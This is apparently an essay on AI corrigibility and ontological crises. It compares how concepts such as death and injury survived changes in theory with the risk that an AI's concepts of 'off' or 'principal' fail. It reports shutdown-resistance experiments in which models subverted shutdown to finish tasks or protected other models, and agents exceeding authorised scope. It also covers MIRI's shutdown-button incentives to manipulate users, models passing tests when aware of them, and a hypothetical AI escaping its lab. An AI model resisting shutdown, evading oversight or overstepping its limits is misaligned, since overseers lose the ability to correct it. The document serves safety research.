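Theory affects perception only up to a point. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out in the 1980s that the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Tycho and Kepler would also agree at dawn that the gap between the sun and the horizon is growing. The old claim that observation doesn't depend on theory therefore seems right about readings but wrong about descriptions of them, and a safety rule needs a description.

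In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave a different reason to expect continuity. On their account, people attach the word "gold" to some samples and then use it for whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody knows what that nature is. A goldsmith in 1500 who had never heard of atomic numbers was still talking about the same metal as a modern chemist, even if his whole theory of metals was wrong. If he mistook a lump of pyrite for gold, he was wrong by the meaning of his own word.

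If an AI's goals worked like this, a change of world model would matter much less. But the account depends on speakers intending the word to refer to whatever has the same nature as the samples, and on their deferring to experts. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and relied on people who could. A term in a utility function comes with no such intention unless the builders supply one.

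The samples behind a word can also have more than one nature. Putnam's example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different chemistry, and people kept the word for both. An AI that learned "off" from past presses of a button would face the same choice if its system ran at three sites, because most of those presses were examples of both one site stopping and all three stopping.

### Temperature, simultaneity and phlogiston

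People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang describes how investigators replaced touch with thermometers, then found that the reference points used to calibrate thermometers also varied. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air from water and heated it well past its usual boiling point without making it boil. In 1777, a Royal Society committee recommended that instrument makers calibrate with the steam above boiling water rather than the water itself.

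Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at freezing and boiling could still disagree in between, with the alcohol one reading about 44 when the mercury one read 50. Nobody could check which was right, because thermometers were the only way to find the real temperature. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Air thermometers agreed better than mercury ones.

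The concept of temperature survived all this, though its original fixed points did not. Chang argues that each new standard started from the previous one, kept most of its results and corrected some. This worked because the investigators treated boiling water as evidence about temperature, not as its definition. If they had defined 100 degrees as whatever temperature boiling water has, they would have had to accept De Luc's superheated water as 100 degrees.

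Simultaneity gained a hidden term. Einstein showed in 1905 that two events in different places can happen at the same time for one observer and at different times for another who is moving. Suppose two operators 300 metres apart turn their keys at the same moment. For someone driving past at 30 metres per second along the line that joins them, the keys turn at times that differ by

v · L / c² = 30 × 300 / (3 × 10⁸)² = 10⁻¹³ seconds

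A factory rule that two keys must be turned together doesn't have to change because of a ten-trillionth of a second. Relativity is even less of a problem for the order of a button press and the motor stopping. The press can stop the motor only through a signal that travels no faster than light, and relativity implies that all observers agree on the order of two events connected this way.

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as combination with a part of the air that he named oxygen. Chemists abandoned phlogiston, but both sides of the dispute had always agreed that a candle in a sealed jar goes out. Some of the old theoretical terms could even be reinterpreted under the new theory. Joseph Priestley called the gas he had collected "dephlogisticated air", and the philosopher Philip Kitcher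 has argued that when Priestley described breathing it, he was referring to oxygen, although phlogiston does not exist.

### Death after the ventilator

Death may be the human concept closest to "the system has stopped". It used to be an observable event. The 1891 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* defined a person as dead once breathing and heartbeat had stopped, according to *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous*, a 1971 article in The Harvard Crimson.

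*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) explains that before mechanical ventilators, when either the brain or the heart and lungs failed, the other soon followed, because the brain needs the blood that the heart and lungs supply and breathing needs signals from the brain. In the language of natural latents, "dead" was redundant, because an observer could work it out from either system. Ventilators ended this redundancy in the middle of the twentieth century by keeping the heart going in people whose brains had stopped working. They made a rare and brief state last, without any change in biologists' theory of the body.

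Clinton distinguishes biological death, a process with many intermediate stages, from social-practical death, the status that changes a patient's rights and what others owe her. That status must begin at a single moment because it determines, for instance, whether a surgeon who removes a heart is killing someone. Once doctors could interrupt or prolong the process of dying, they and legal authorities had to choose that moment.

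In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a Harvard Medical School committee set out "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death". It gave largely practical reasons, such as the burden on families and on hospitals short of beds. The committee required that a patient have no brainstem reflexes, no unaided breathing and a flat electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Time* reported that doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and find no change. Only a specialist with equipment could observe these results, while a relative at the bedside would find a warm body with a pulse.

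In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart of Bruce Tucker, who had suffered a cerebral haemorrhage, without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, on the ground that the state of his brain meant he was already dead before the operation. By then Kansas had passed a law with two definitions of death, one based on circulation and one on the brain. Other states followed with different wording, so the same patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

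In 1972, Alexander Capron and Leon Kass separated four levels in the definition of death: the basic concept, general physiological standards, operational criteria, and specific tests. Legislators could set the standards and doctors could revise the tests as medicine improved, without anyone having to agree on the concept. The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, a model law for states to copy, took this approach. It counts a person as dead after either the "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or that of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". A presidential commission backed it in 1981, and Clinton counts 37 states that have it now. Like the rule that tells a warehouse robot to halt if any one of several things has happened, the Act requires only one of its conditions to be met.

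But the tests did not match the standards. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) explains that the commission wanted doctors to look for brain functions that show up on examination, such as breathing and reflexes, and to ignore activity in isolated cells. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, falls between these categories. It controls a hormone that keeps the body from losing too much water, and in up to half of the patients who meet the accepted tests, it still works well enough to prevent that loss. The tests classify these patients as dead even though some function of the "entire brain" continues.

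Britain instead defines death by the loss of brainstem function, and *Brain Stem Death* (Debroy, 2026) reports that India does too. The philosopher Robert Veatch argued that permanent loss of consciousness is enough to count as death. The table applies these rules and the old one to four patients.

| Patient | Heartbeat and breathing | US model law as written | British rule | Veatch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
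| On a ventilator, all brain function lost | Alive | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| The same, but the hypothalamus still controls the hormone | Alive | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| On a ventilator, brainstem lost, upper brain spared | Alive | Alive | Dead | Unclear |
| Permanently unconscious, breathing unaided | Alive | Alive | Alive | Dead |

Even when people agree on every heartbeat and hormone level in the table, the four rules can give different answers about who has died. Veatch's rule would classify some people as dead who are legally alive in every country, and medical societies have consistently rejected it.

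The word "irreversible" also turned out to have two meanings. When a patient has asked not to be resuscitated, doctors can declare death as soon as the heart stops, because nobody will restart it. Bernat calls this permanent cessation. Irreversible cessation would mean that nobody *could* restart it, which is much harder to prove. Capron, who directed the commission's staff, later told Bernat that they had used the words interchangeably and had meant "permanent". The distinction makes no difference for most patients, but doctors typically declare organ donors dead about five minutes after circulation stops, so it can determine whether donors are legally dead when surgeons begin.

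After doctors declare death, some surgical teams now clamp the vessels that lead to the donor's brain and use a pump to restart circulation in the body. According to Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024), the American College of Physicians objected in 2021 that the finding of irreversibility had apparently been wrong, since circulation came back. Replacing "irreversible" with "permanent" doesn't help, because the team does restart circulation. Defenders can answer that the donor's brain has stopped for good, but then they are relying on the brain definition of death for a patient whom doctors declared dead by the circulatory one.

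Retrieval teams have reported signs of life when blood seemed to reach the brain, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). On 6 November 2026, the US transplant network approved its first national policy on the procedure, which directs surgeons to cut the vessels as well as clamp them. The policy does not settle whether the donor was dead.

The need for organs also puts pressure on ordinary declarations of death, and a clear, observable criterion gives less protection when the people applying it have a stake in the answer. US health officials investigated reports that organ procurement workers had pressed doctors to proceed while patients showed signs of life. In 351 cases where a planned donation did not go ahead, they found at least 28 patients who may not have been dead when the process began, according to NZ Herald's *Organ retrieval reforms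 ordered after some donors showed 'signs of life'*.

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the model law, began revising it in 2020. One draft would have replaced the criterion of losing all brain functions with permanent coma, loss of unaided breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes, which is what doctors test for. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops objected that this meant "partial brain death" (NCBC and USCCB, 2023). Other proposals would have dropped brain death altogether, according to *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*. Legal scholars had earlier suggested calling it a legal fiction. The commission paused the work indefinitely in 2023.

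The people involved explain the deadlock differently. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), who led the drafting committee, wrote in *By Statute or by Common Law?* that broad agreement would need more time and discussion. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, attributes the deadlock to a scientific error. The 1980 law assumed that the body soon dies without the brain to coordinate it, but some patients' bodies have lived on for years after the diagnosis. If the commentary is right, new knowledge undermined the reason for the definition as well as its wording.

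Families contest the tests too. New Jersey has exempted people with religious objections from brain-based declarations of death since 1991. In 2026 the parents of a two-year-old who had nearly drowned sued a Texas hospital to stop it from testing whether she was brain dead (Ma 2026, *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny*).

These cases are a small share of deaths. Thumma and colleagues put brain-based declarations at under 0.5% of deaths in the United States and about 2% of those in hospitals. Disputes over organ donors add some more. For nearly everyone else, the old signs still work. The concept of death became unclear in rare cases, but people kept using it because inheritance, widowhood and surgery all require a single moment when a person's status changes.

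### Injury that appears only in the statistics

The concept of injury went through a similar change without a crisis. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and the people who worked with them soon had visible burns on their hands. Cancers appeared years later. Long-term studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki then showed that the cancer rate rose with the radiation dose, although no one could tell from a single survivor's tumour whether radiation had caused it.

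Radiation scientists now separate two kinds of harm. Burns and other tissue damage occur above a threshold dose and get worse as the dose increases. For cancer, a higher dose raises the probability of the disease but doesn't make it more severe. The International Commission on Radiological Protection uses a lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 5% per sievert, the unit of dose. If 10,000 people each receive a hundredth of a sievert, the expected number of extra deaths is

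10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

About 2,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, give or take about 40 by chance, so nobody could find the five. There may not be five, since the evidence at such low doses is weak and the calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose.

A care robot with the rule "never injure a patient" would have trouble applying it to radiation. One chest CT scan gives roughly 0.007 sieverts, which on the same assumption means a fatal cancer for about one patient in 3,000. If a raised probability of cancer counts as injury, the robot must refuse every scan, and if it doesn't, the robot can ignore a leaking radiation source. Doctors weigh the risk against what the scan may reveal, and to do that the robot would need to know how much a diagnosis is worth to the patient. In this case, the simple rule needs some of the wider values it was supposed to replace.

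Governments set thresholds so that they could decide claims. In 2000 the US Congress set up compensation for nuclear weapons workers whose cancer was at least as likely as not to have come from their work. If the exposure raised a worker's risk by a fraction r, the probability that it caused the cancer is usually calculated as r / (1 + r). A 25% increase in risk gives a probability of 0.2, and the risk must double for the probability to reach 0.5. Congress favoured the workers by telling officials to use the upper end of the uncertainty range.

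Even when damage is visible, it can be unclear whether it counts as an injury. Asbestos can leave scars on the lining of the lungs that show on a scan but cause no symptoms. In 2007 the House of Lords ruled that these scars were not an injury for which a worker could sue, but in 2009 the Scottish Parliament passed a law that made them one in Scotland. The dispute did not raise doubts about clear injuries such as a broken wrist.

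### Faith, pain and persons

Scientific change has also challenged human values. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) uses de Blanc's term "ontological crisis" to describe a household robot that collects spare change and crashes when a prankster replaces its model of coins and furniture with particle physics. People did not break down in this way when they learned that they consist of atoms.

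Wei Dai's explanation is that people kept their old world model, made up of themselves, other people and mindless matter, and learned to use physics for particular predictions. In that model, another person's pain is a basic property of the person, so nobody has had to work out which patterns of particles amount to pain. He thinks this is clever but doubts that it will last if people can one day copy or merge their minds.

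Wei Dai also disputes the standard example of a human ontological crisis, the loss of religious faith. pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness call it a clear case, but he thinks a world of gods, people and matter is much like the same world with the number of gods set to zero. A commenter on his essay gave a reason to think the change could be larger. Suppose a believer ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, so that no amount of earthly good could outweigh the slightest increase in the chance of it. Almost every choice affects that chance a little, so her other values rarely determine what she does. When she stops believing, her choices suddenly depend entirely on those values, and she may never have worked out how they compare.

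People do get through this. Another commenter described being depressed for about two weeks after giving up the idea that the universe has a meaning, then caring about life as much as before, on a different basis. This is only one person's account, from a website for people who enjoy such questions. The concept of free will has split much as the concept of death did. Some people deny that humans are purely physical, some redefine free will to fit with physics, and others stop believing in it. Courts still ask whether a defendant acted freely.

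In *Ontological Crises* (2018), Bayesian Investor complains that writers usually choose examples in which the right resolution seems fairly obvious. A harder case is someone whose every obligation rests on keeping her dead ancestors happy. If she concludes that they no longer exist, she might abandon the obligations, find new grounds for them, or decide that honouring her ancestors never required them to be aware of it. A better understanding of death would not settle which she should choose.

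### Whether the modest concepts did better

In this record, the simple safety concepts survived slightly better than other human concepts. "Death" and "injury" still apply to nearly all their ordinary cases and became unclear only in unusual ones. But the same is true of "pain" and "person", and their hard cases, such as when a fetus can first feel pain, are no stranger than the hard cases for "death", such as a donor whose circulation restarts. The concepts that disappeared, such as phlogiston for chemists and God for some believers, referred to things people had posited to explain what they saw. In human history, whether people deal with a thing every day seems to predict the survival of its concept better than whether the concept is simple, and people deal every day with much of what they value.

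The observable anchors gave disputes a shared starting point. Doctors and bishops who disagree about brain death can usually agree on what the monitor shows, and can name the function and the test that divide them. After almost sixty years they still disagree, but the disagreement has stayed explicit. The comparison with "person" is also unfair to death, because the ventilator created real patients whom the old concept of death didn't fit, whereas "person" has not yet been tested on anyone who can be copied.

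Two things limit how far this carries over to an AI. First, people who change their theories keep the same bodies and brains, and most of their old vocabulary, so a doctor who knows about the hypothalamus can still understand what a grieving family means by "alive". An AI that reorganizes its representations in training may keep nothing comparable. Second, people wanted their concepts to survive. Regnault wanted to measure what earlier investigators had called temperature, and the lawyers who rewrote the definition of death were trying to keep protecting the dying.

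Committees, courts and legislatures decided the hard cases. Some had their own interests, such as the hospitals' need for beds and organs, but they acted in public, and opponents could sue, lobby or publish. An AI that decides what "off" means when it would rather keep running has a stake in the answer, and it may not leave a record that others could use to challenge its decision.

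## Which kind of concept is easier to repair once it fails

When ventilators made the old definition of death unusable, doctors noticed, and legislatures could adopt a new one. If every concept fails under some change of world model, what happens after a concept fails matters as much as how often it fails. To repair an AI's goal, somebody has to notice that a term in it now refers to the wrong thing, and the AI has to let them change it.

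Simple safety concepts could be easier to repair than human values, even if a concept like "button" were as likely to fail as one like "loneliness". The concept of the user's instruction matters most, because people can use it to explain what the other concepts should have meant.

### Telling an AI what it got wrong

Suppose an AI that runs at three sites adopts a new world model and now takes "off" to mean that site one has stopped. An operator presses the button, sees the other two sites still working, and tells the AI that "off" covers all three. If the AI still follows instructions, this correction is enough to repair the concept, which is a large part of Herd's case for building AIs that follow instructions. Suppose instead that an AI pursuing full human values stops valuing friendship when its world model changes. Restoring friendship would waste resources by the standard of its current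 goal, so it has a reason to refuse the correction, or to agree and carry on as before.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Eliciting latent knowledge", argued that an agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted copy of what its overseer wants, it will pass the distortion on, and later versions may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead towards the same place, and Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction.

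Suppose each change of world model adds ten mistakes to an AI's goals. After ten changes, an AI that nobody corrects has 100 mistakes. If people instead find and fix half of the outstanding mistakes after each change, no more than ten remain after each round of fixing.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises the question of whether an AI that aims at human values might also have a basin of attraction. In a weak sense it might, because an AI that cares about what people would want on reflection has a reason to find out, and it would correct some of its errors along the way. But it would judge each correction by the goal it already has. If that goal no longer includes friendship, more reflection will make the AI better at pursuing the rest of the goal without giving it a reason to add friendship back.

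An AI that merely obeys is also harder to repair than one that volunteers information. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Harms imagines a spy in the server room who is waiting to tamper with an AI, and a principal who doesn't know about the spy and orders the AI to shut down. An obedient AI would just shut down, while a corrigible one would warn her about the spy first. In the three-site example, an obedient AI would stop site one and leave the operator to discover the rest, while a corrigible AI would tell her that two sites were still running.

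### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, has tested how well language models accept shutdown and how much a clearer instruction helps. In an experiment it reported in September 2025, models worked through a series of simple questions and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later questions. The team's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

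The wording of the prompt made a large difference. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 67% of runs after the researchers clearly told it to accept shutdown even with the task unfinished. When they added that this took priority over every other instruction, the figure fell to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing orders, than when it was in the user's message.

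In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's set-up. They concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it explicitly that accepting shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. A model told to finish a task has a reason to prevent anything that would interrupt the task, even if it has no general wish to keep existing. People on both sides of the exchange now think that a drive to finish the task explains much of the behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* goes further and suggests reading most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 as evidence against widespread resistance.

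These results are fairly encouraging about repair. The researchers noticed a failure, changed a sentence or two, and most of the failure went away. The remaining 2% failure rate is still high for an off-switch. If each attempt to stop the system fails independently at that rate, an operator who makes fifty attempts has a 64% chance of at least one failure.

Others have since tried similar tests. Palisade's set-up is simple enough that a participant in a one-week BlueDot project sprint set out to rebuild it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a December 2025 Palisade test in which a robot also showed some resistance. Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, more so when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying a protective instinct found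 in human writing, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases of their agents going beyond their authorised scope.

Nobody has traced any of these failures to a change of world model, and Palisade's experiment could not have detected one because it compared the same finished models under different prompts. The models evidently had a concept of shutdown, since a clearer order changed their behavior, but they lacked a clear ranking of two instructions. The tests therefore show that people can often correct a system through a language they share with it. They don't show whether this would work on a system that no longer represented people or orders in the same way.

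### Finding the programmers again

An AI that doubts its goal can ask its programmers only if its concept of "programmer" still works. Arbital's article on ontology identification considers a diamond maximizer that asks its programmers when it can't decide whether a nucleus with six protons is carbon. If its builders defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the AI now finds only quantum fields, it can't locate them. It can't ask them who they are either, because it would have to find them first.

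In practice the AI would probably have a channel for messages, so it could send a question down a wire and get an answer even if its beliefs about what wires are made of changed. But it also has to know whose answers count, or it will accept them from anyone who gets hold of the channel.

A forum commenter compared Christiano's basin to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. As long as the probe receives their commands and reprograms itself accordingly, they can fix nearly anything else about it, including which programming language it accepts. But if they upload instructions that don't work even once, it stops responding to all later signals. An AI's concept of its principal is like the radio, because people need it to correct the AI's other concepts. They can repair "off" or "injury" after a bad rebinding, but may have no way to repair anything after a bad rebinding of "principal".

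Arbital suggests identifying the programmers as the agents that caused the AI's code. The builders would write a program that searches the world model for whatever fits this description, and rerun it after each update, instead of pointing the goal at a fixed entry in the model. One advantage is that the AI can read its own code, which stays the same whether the AI believes in atoms or fields. Another is that the description doesn't mention what programmers are made of. But the search needs a world model that represents causes. In a causal network, the AI could trace the links back from its code to whoever wrote it, while no one can look up a cause inside the black-box programs that AIXI considers.

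But code has many causes. For a current language model, the search would return the engineers, but also the managers who set their deadlines and the millions of people whose writing went into the training data. Most of the "code" is numbers set by a training process, which Kenton and colleagues' method classes as an agent. A thief who alters the code becomes one of its causes, and an engineer who wrote part of it remains one after she leaves the company. People who cause the code usually have authority over it, but only the authority matters for correction.

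The description also relies on "agent" and "cause", two of the concepts that a deeper world model might describe differently, so it shortens the regress without ending it. "Cause" is the safer of the two, because any AI that makes plans needs some version of it.

Arbital also credits Christiano with a stranger difficulty. An advanced enough AI could reason about distant superintelligences and predict that one of them has decided to simulate many AIs with exactly the same inputs as its own. The AI couldn't tell whether it was one of the simulated copies, so the most probable cause of its inputs might be the distant superintelligence, which could make that cause anything it liked. If the AI traced the origin of its code by the same reasoning, whoever ran the simulations would count as its programmers. This would take a far more capable system than any that exists, but people would badly need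 to be able to correct such a system.

It would be simpler for the AI to ask before its old world model is gone. If it ran the old and new models side by side, it could use the old one to find its programmers and then ask them which part of the new one referred to them. Investigators of temperature similarly compared each new thermometer with the one it replaced. But the AI would have to know that its model was changing, and the warehouse robot that gradually stopped updating its list of objects had no obvious moment to ask.

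### Brittle proxies

Finding the programmers doesn't help if the AI doesn't want their corrections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that AI that companies build with current methods probably won't want them. MIRI gave its reasons in 2025 in online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the relevant parts.

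MIRI expects that training an AI to behave corrigibly will produce "brittle proxies for corrigibility", meaning habits that look right in training but serve a slightly different goal. Suppose developers reward an assistant for pausing whenever its supervisor objects. It might learn either to accept correction or to avoid objections. Both habits produce the same behaviour until the assistant can hide what it is doing from the supervisor. MIRI adds that an AI that has learned to predict human text may just play the part of a corrigible assistant in tests.

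MIRI also argues that corrigibility conflicts with the reasoning that makes an AI capable. It compares a change of goals to a pill that would make you want to murder people. You would refuse it now, even though you would be content after taking it. Solving hard problems also means getting around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguard is an obstacle whenever it interferes with the AI's objective. Developers could tell the AI to suspend that kind of thinking when somebody tries to correct it, but MIRI expects such exceptions to be fragile.

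MIRI studied a very simple version of this conflict. An AI has two utility functions. U₁ rewards it for following instructions, U₂ rewards it for shutting down cleanly, and a button should switch it from U₁ to U₂. If the programmers just add code that makes the switch, the AI will try to prevent the press or remove the code, because by U₁ the switch is a loss. So they give it a single function V, which equals U₁ if nobody has pressed the button and U₂ if someone has. Now the AI has no reason to remove the code, but it prefers whichever of the two situations it expects to score better in. The programmers can scale the functions so that the scores are equal, but they won't stay equal. With invented numbers:

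| | Expected score if nobody presses | Expected score if someone presses | What the AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | No preference |
| After a setback in its work | 6 | 10 | That someone presses |
| After a lucky break | 14 | 10 | That nobody presses |

After a setback, the AI has a reason to frighten its user into pressing the button. MIRI held workshops on the problem with participants who included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but no one found a good solution.

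MIRI now wishes it had called the shutdown button problem a preference-learning problem. The button gives the AI one yes-or-no answer from a person, and the AI should let that answer change what it wants. An operator who tells an AI what "off" covers is also giving it such an answer. The AI might remove the part of itself that accepts these answers, or steer the operator towards the answer that is easiest to satisfy. It might also predict all her answers in advance, act on the predictions, and ignore her when she says she made a mistake.

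MIRI takes its failed attempts as a sign that accepting correction is "anti-natural" for any capable planner. Hudson's later result weakens that inference, because an agent with Hudson's transformed goal has no incentive to block updates that arrive through designated channels. But Hudson's agent considers only the score for its current action, while MIRI is concerned with AIs that plan far ahead.

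Harms, who works at MIRI, explains the failure differently. He thinks his colleagues tried to build corrigibility out of parts, which he compares to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together. He would give an AI no goal except corrigibility, because one that also wants to make paperclips will always have something to lose from a correction. He accepts that training would produce proxies for corrigibility. "But maybe so what?" he says in the 80,000 Hours interview. An AI with an imperfect proxy might still search its own code for things people would regard as flaws and report them. People could then correct it slowly, provided it didn't become much more powerful than them in the meantime.

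### Harms and Gillen on near misses

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Harms and Gillen both opposed building a superintelligence with present methods, and both preferred corrigibility to full human values as a target. Gillen wasn't convinced that corrigibility was simpler. He preferred it because success would let people work towards an AI with good values by trial and error, whereas a direct attempt at good values has to succeed the first time. They disagreed about whether people could reach corrigibility by fixing one flaw after another.

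Harms illustrates his view with a robot that wants only to switch itself off. If training goes slightly wrong, the robot might want never to be on again and try to take over the world so that nobody can restart it. The error might instead be harmless, and the robot would just switch off without helping its makers find the error. An AI that is almost corrigible might notice that certain inputs would make it try to seize power, and warn its developers before anybody used those inputs.

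He concedes that this might not happen. He imagines an AI that is 99% corrigible and cares about paperclips with the remaining 1%. Helping its developers satisfies the larger part, and escaping from the laboratory satisfies the smaller. Suppose full cooperation is worth 1 on the corrigibility scale and escape is worth 0, while escape yields an amount K on the paperclip scale and cooperation yields 0. The AI then escapes if

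0.01 × K > 0.99 × 1, that is, if K > 99

An AI that could expect a K of 50 from escaping would cooperate. If it later became able to get 200, it would escape, even though its values hadn't changed. Harms regards the balance between an almost-corrigible AI's helpfulness and its other drives as an open question. When his interviewer asked how anyone could know which side would win, he said that you don't, and that people who try this are threatening everyone on earth.

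In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Gillen asks the reader to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, with only a lake to test it on. Testing on the lake will quickly reveal leaks and drag, but most of the remaining work is predicting what storms, salt and age will do, which requires a theory. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen lists several human weaknesses that only show under that sort of strain, including a vulnerability to shifts in ontology after thinking about infinities and strange hypothetical cases.

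So Gillen expects trial and error to fix every problem that tests can detect and then, in his phrase, run out of fuel. The usual repair makes this worse. When developers see bad behaviour, they add examples of it to the training data and the behaviour goes away, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the test. Gillen doesn't think the AI can help much either, because it also has to guess how it will react to conditions it hasn't met. In the debate he added that corrigibility has to be simple by the standards of the training process. Even if a description seems short to Harms, training may settle on a different solution that fits the same examples.

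A reader of Gillen's essay asked why an AI couldn't go through a middle period in which it runs into problems and reports them, much as religious people often lose their faith in stages, with suspicions long before the end. Gillen agreed that this could happen, but thought the change would usually be quick once an AI turned its attention to a flawed belief. Another commenter, apparently Herd, agreed that "there really isn't much of a basin", but hoped that AI of roughly human ability could still be useful before it discovered that its goals differed from ours.

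Gillen also changed Harms's mind about the ball in the bowl. The ball rolls smoothly, but Harms now thinks a little more training may change behaviour a lot, just as a model may suddenly become able to multiply three-digit numbers. In his November 2025 critique of his own work, Harms wrote that he now expects the cycle of finding and fixing flaws to end long before an agent's corrigibility is robust to shifts of ontology. This concession is important because modest concepts need to survive such shifts.

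Mistakes that tests can't reveal would not remove all of the advantage of modest concepts. Take the AI that picks up ten mistakes with each change of world model, and suppose that no test can reveal four of them. If people fix half of all the detectable mistakes present after each change, about 46 mistakes will remain after ten changes, 40 of them undetectable. That is much worse than the roughly ten that would remain if tests could reveal every mistake, but much better than the 100 that would remain if people fixed none. The comparison between modest concepts and human values then depends on how many of the mistakes in each are undetectable.

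Mistakes about an off-switch are relatively easy to detect. If pressing the button stops all three sites with probability 0.81, ten drills in a row will all succeed only about 12% of the time (0.81¹⁰), so a few minutes of testing will probably expose the problem. The testers have to check every site, because every drill will succeed if they check only site one. Nobody can run a drill for friendship, and if an AI had a slightly wrong idea of what friends owe each other, the mistake would seem like a difference of opinion. But Gillen points out that a capable AI can easily pass drills if it knows it is being tested, and a drill won't reveal what happens to a copy the AI makes just before a real press unless the testers thought to check for copies.

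### Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon

Even an AI that welcomes corrections needs somebody to decide what the correct answer is. The diamond maximizer's old goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Only about one atom in a trillion in ordinary carbon is carbon-14, so the AI's past scores would be practically the same whether it gave those atoms full value, no value or a negative value. It can learn from physics how carbon-14 differs from other carbon, but not whether the difference matters to the people who wanted diamonds.

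De Blanc's method would translate both kinds of carbon into the old "carbon" and score them equally. That may be a sensible default, but it is still a choice about values. In Arbital's chimpanzee example, people can agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about whether to care for it as they care for a person. Arbital concludes that rebinding may involve considerations of any complexity, and suggests separating the routine part from the hard part. The AI would attach "carbon" to the clear cases, such as carbon-12, then list the doubtful ones and ask about them.

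The modest concepts also have doubtful cases like these. If a worker's sleeve is caught in a machine at site one, the system is "off" for her purposes once site one has stopped. If the operators press the button because they suspect the AI of deceiving them, it isn't off until every site has stopped. Which reading is right depends on why someone wanted the system to stop, not on the wiring. The disputes over CT scans and painless lung scars show that "injury" has such cases too.

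Modest concepts usually allow a cautious answer while people make up their minds. An AI that doesn't know which sites "off" covers can stop all three and ask, and in most cases it loses only an hour's work. An AI that manages the world's resources for the benefit of persons has no similar way to postpone deciding whether chimpanzees are persons, because every allocation it makes depends on the answer. Harms sees this as a main attraction of corrigibility. People still decide what is good, and the AI only has to keep them able to do so. But if site two controls a hospital's ventilators, stopping everything may kill patients, and the AI needs to know a good deal about what its operators care about to recognize the exception.

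Corrections can also be ambiguous. Suppose a woman who is giving up smoking tells her assistant never to order cigarettes, even if she asks for them, and a week later tells it to order some. The second instruction might correct the first, or it might be what the first was meant to guard against. An assistant that always obeys the latest instruction sides with the version of her that wants to smoke over the version that wants to quit, though she never told it which was its principal.
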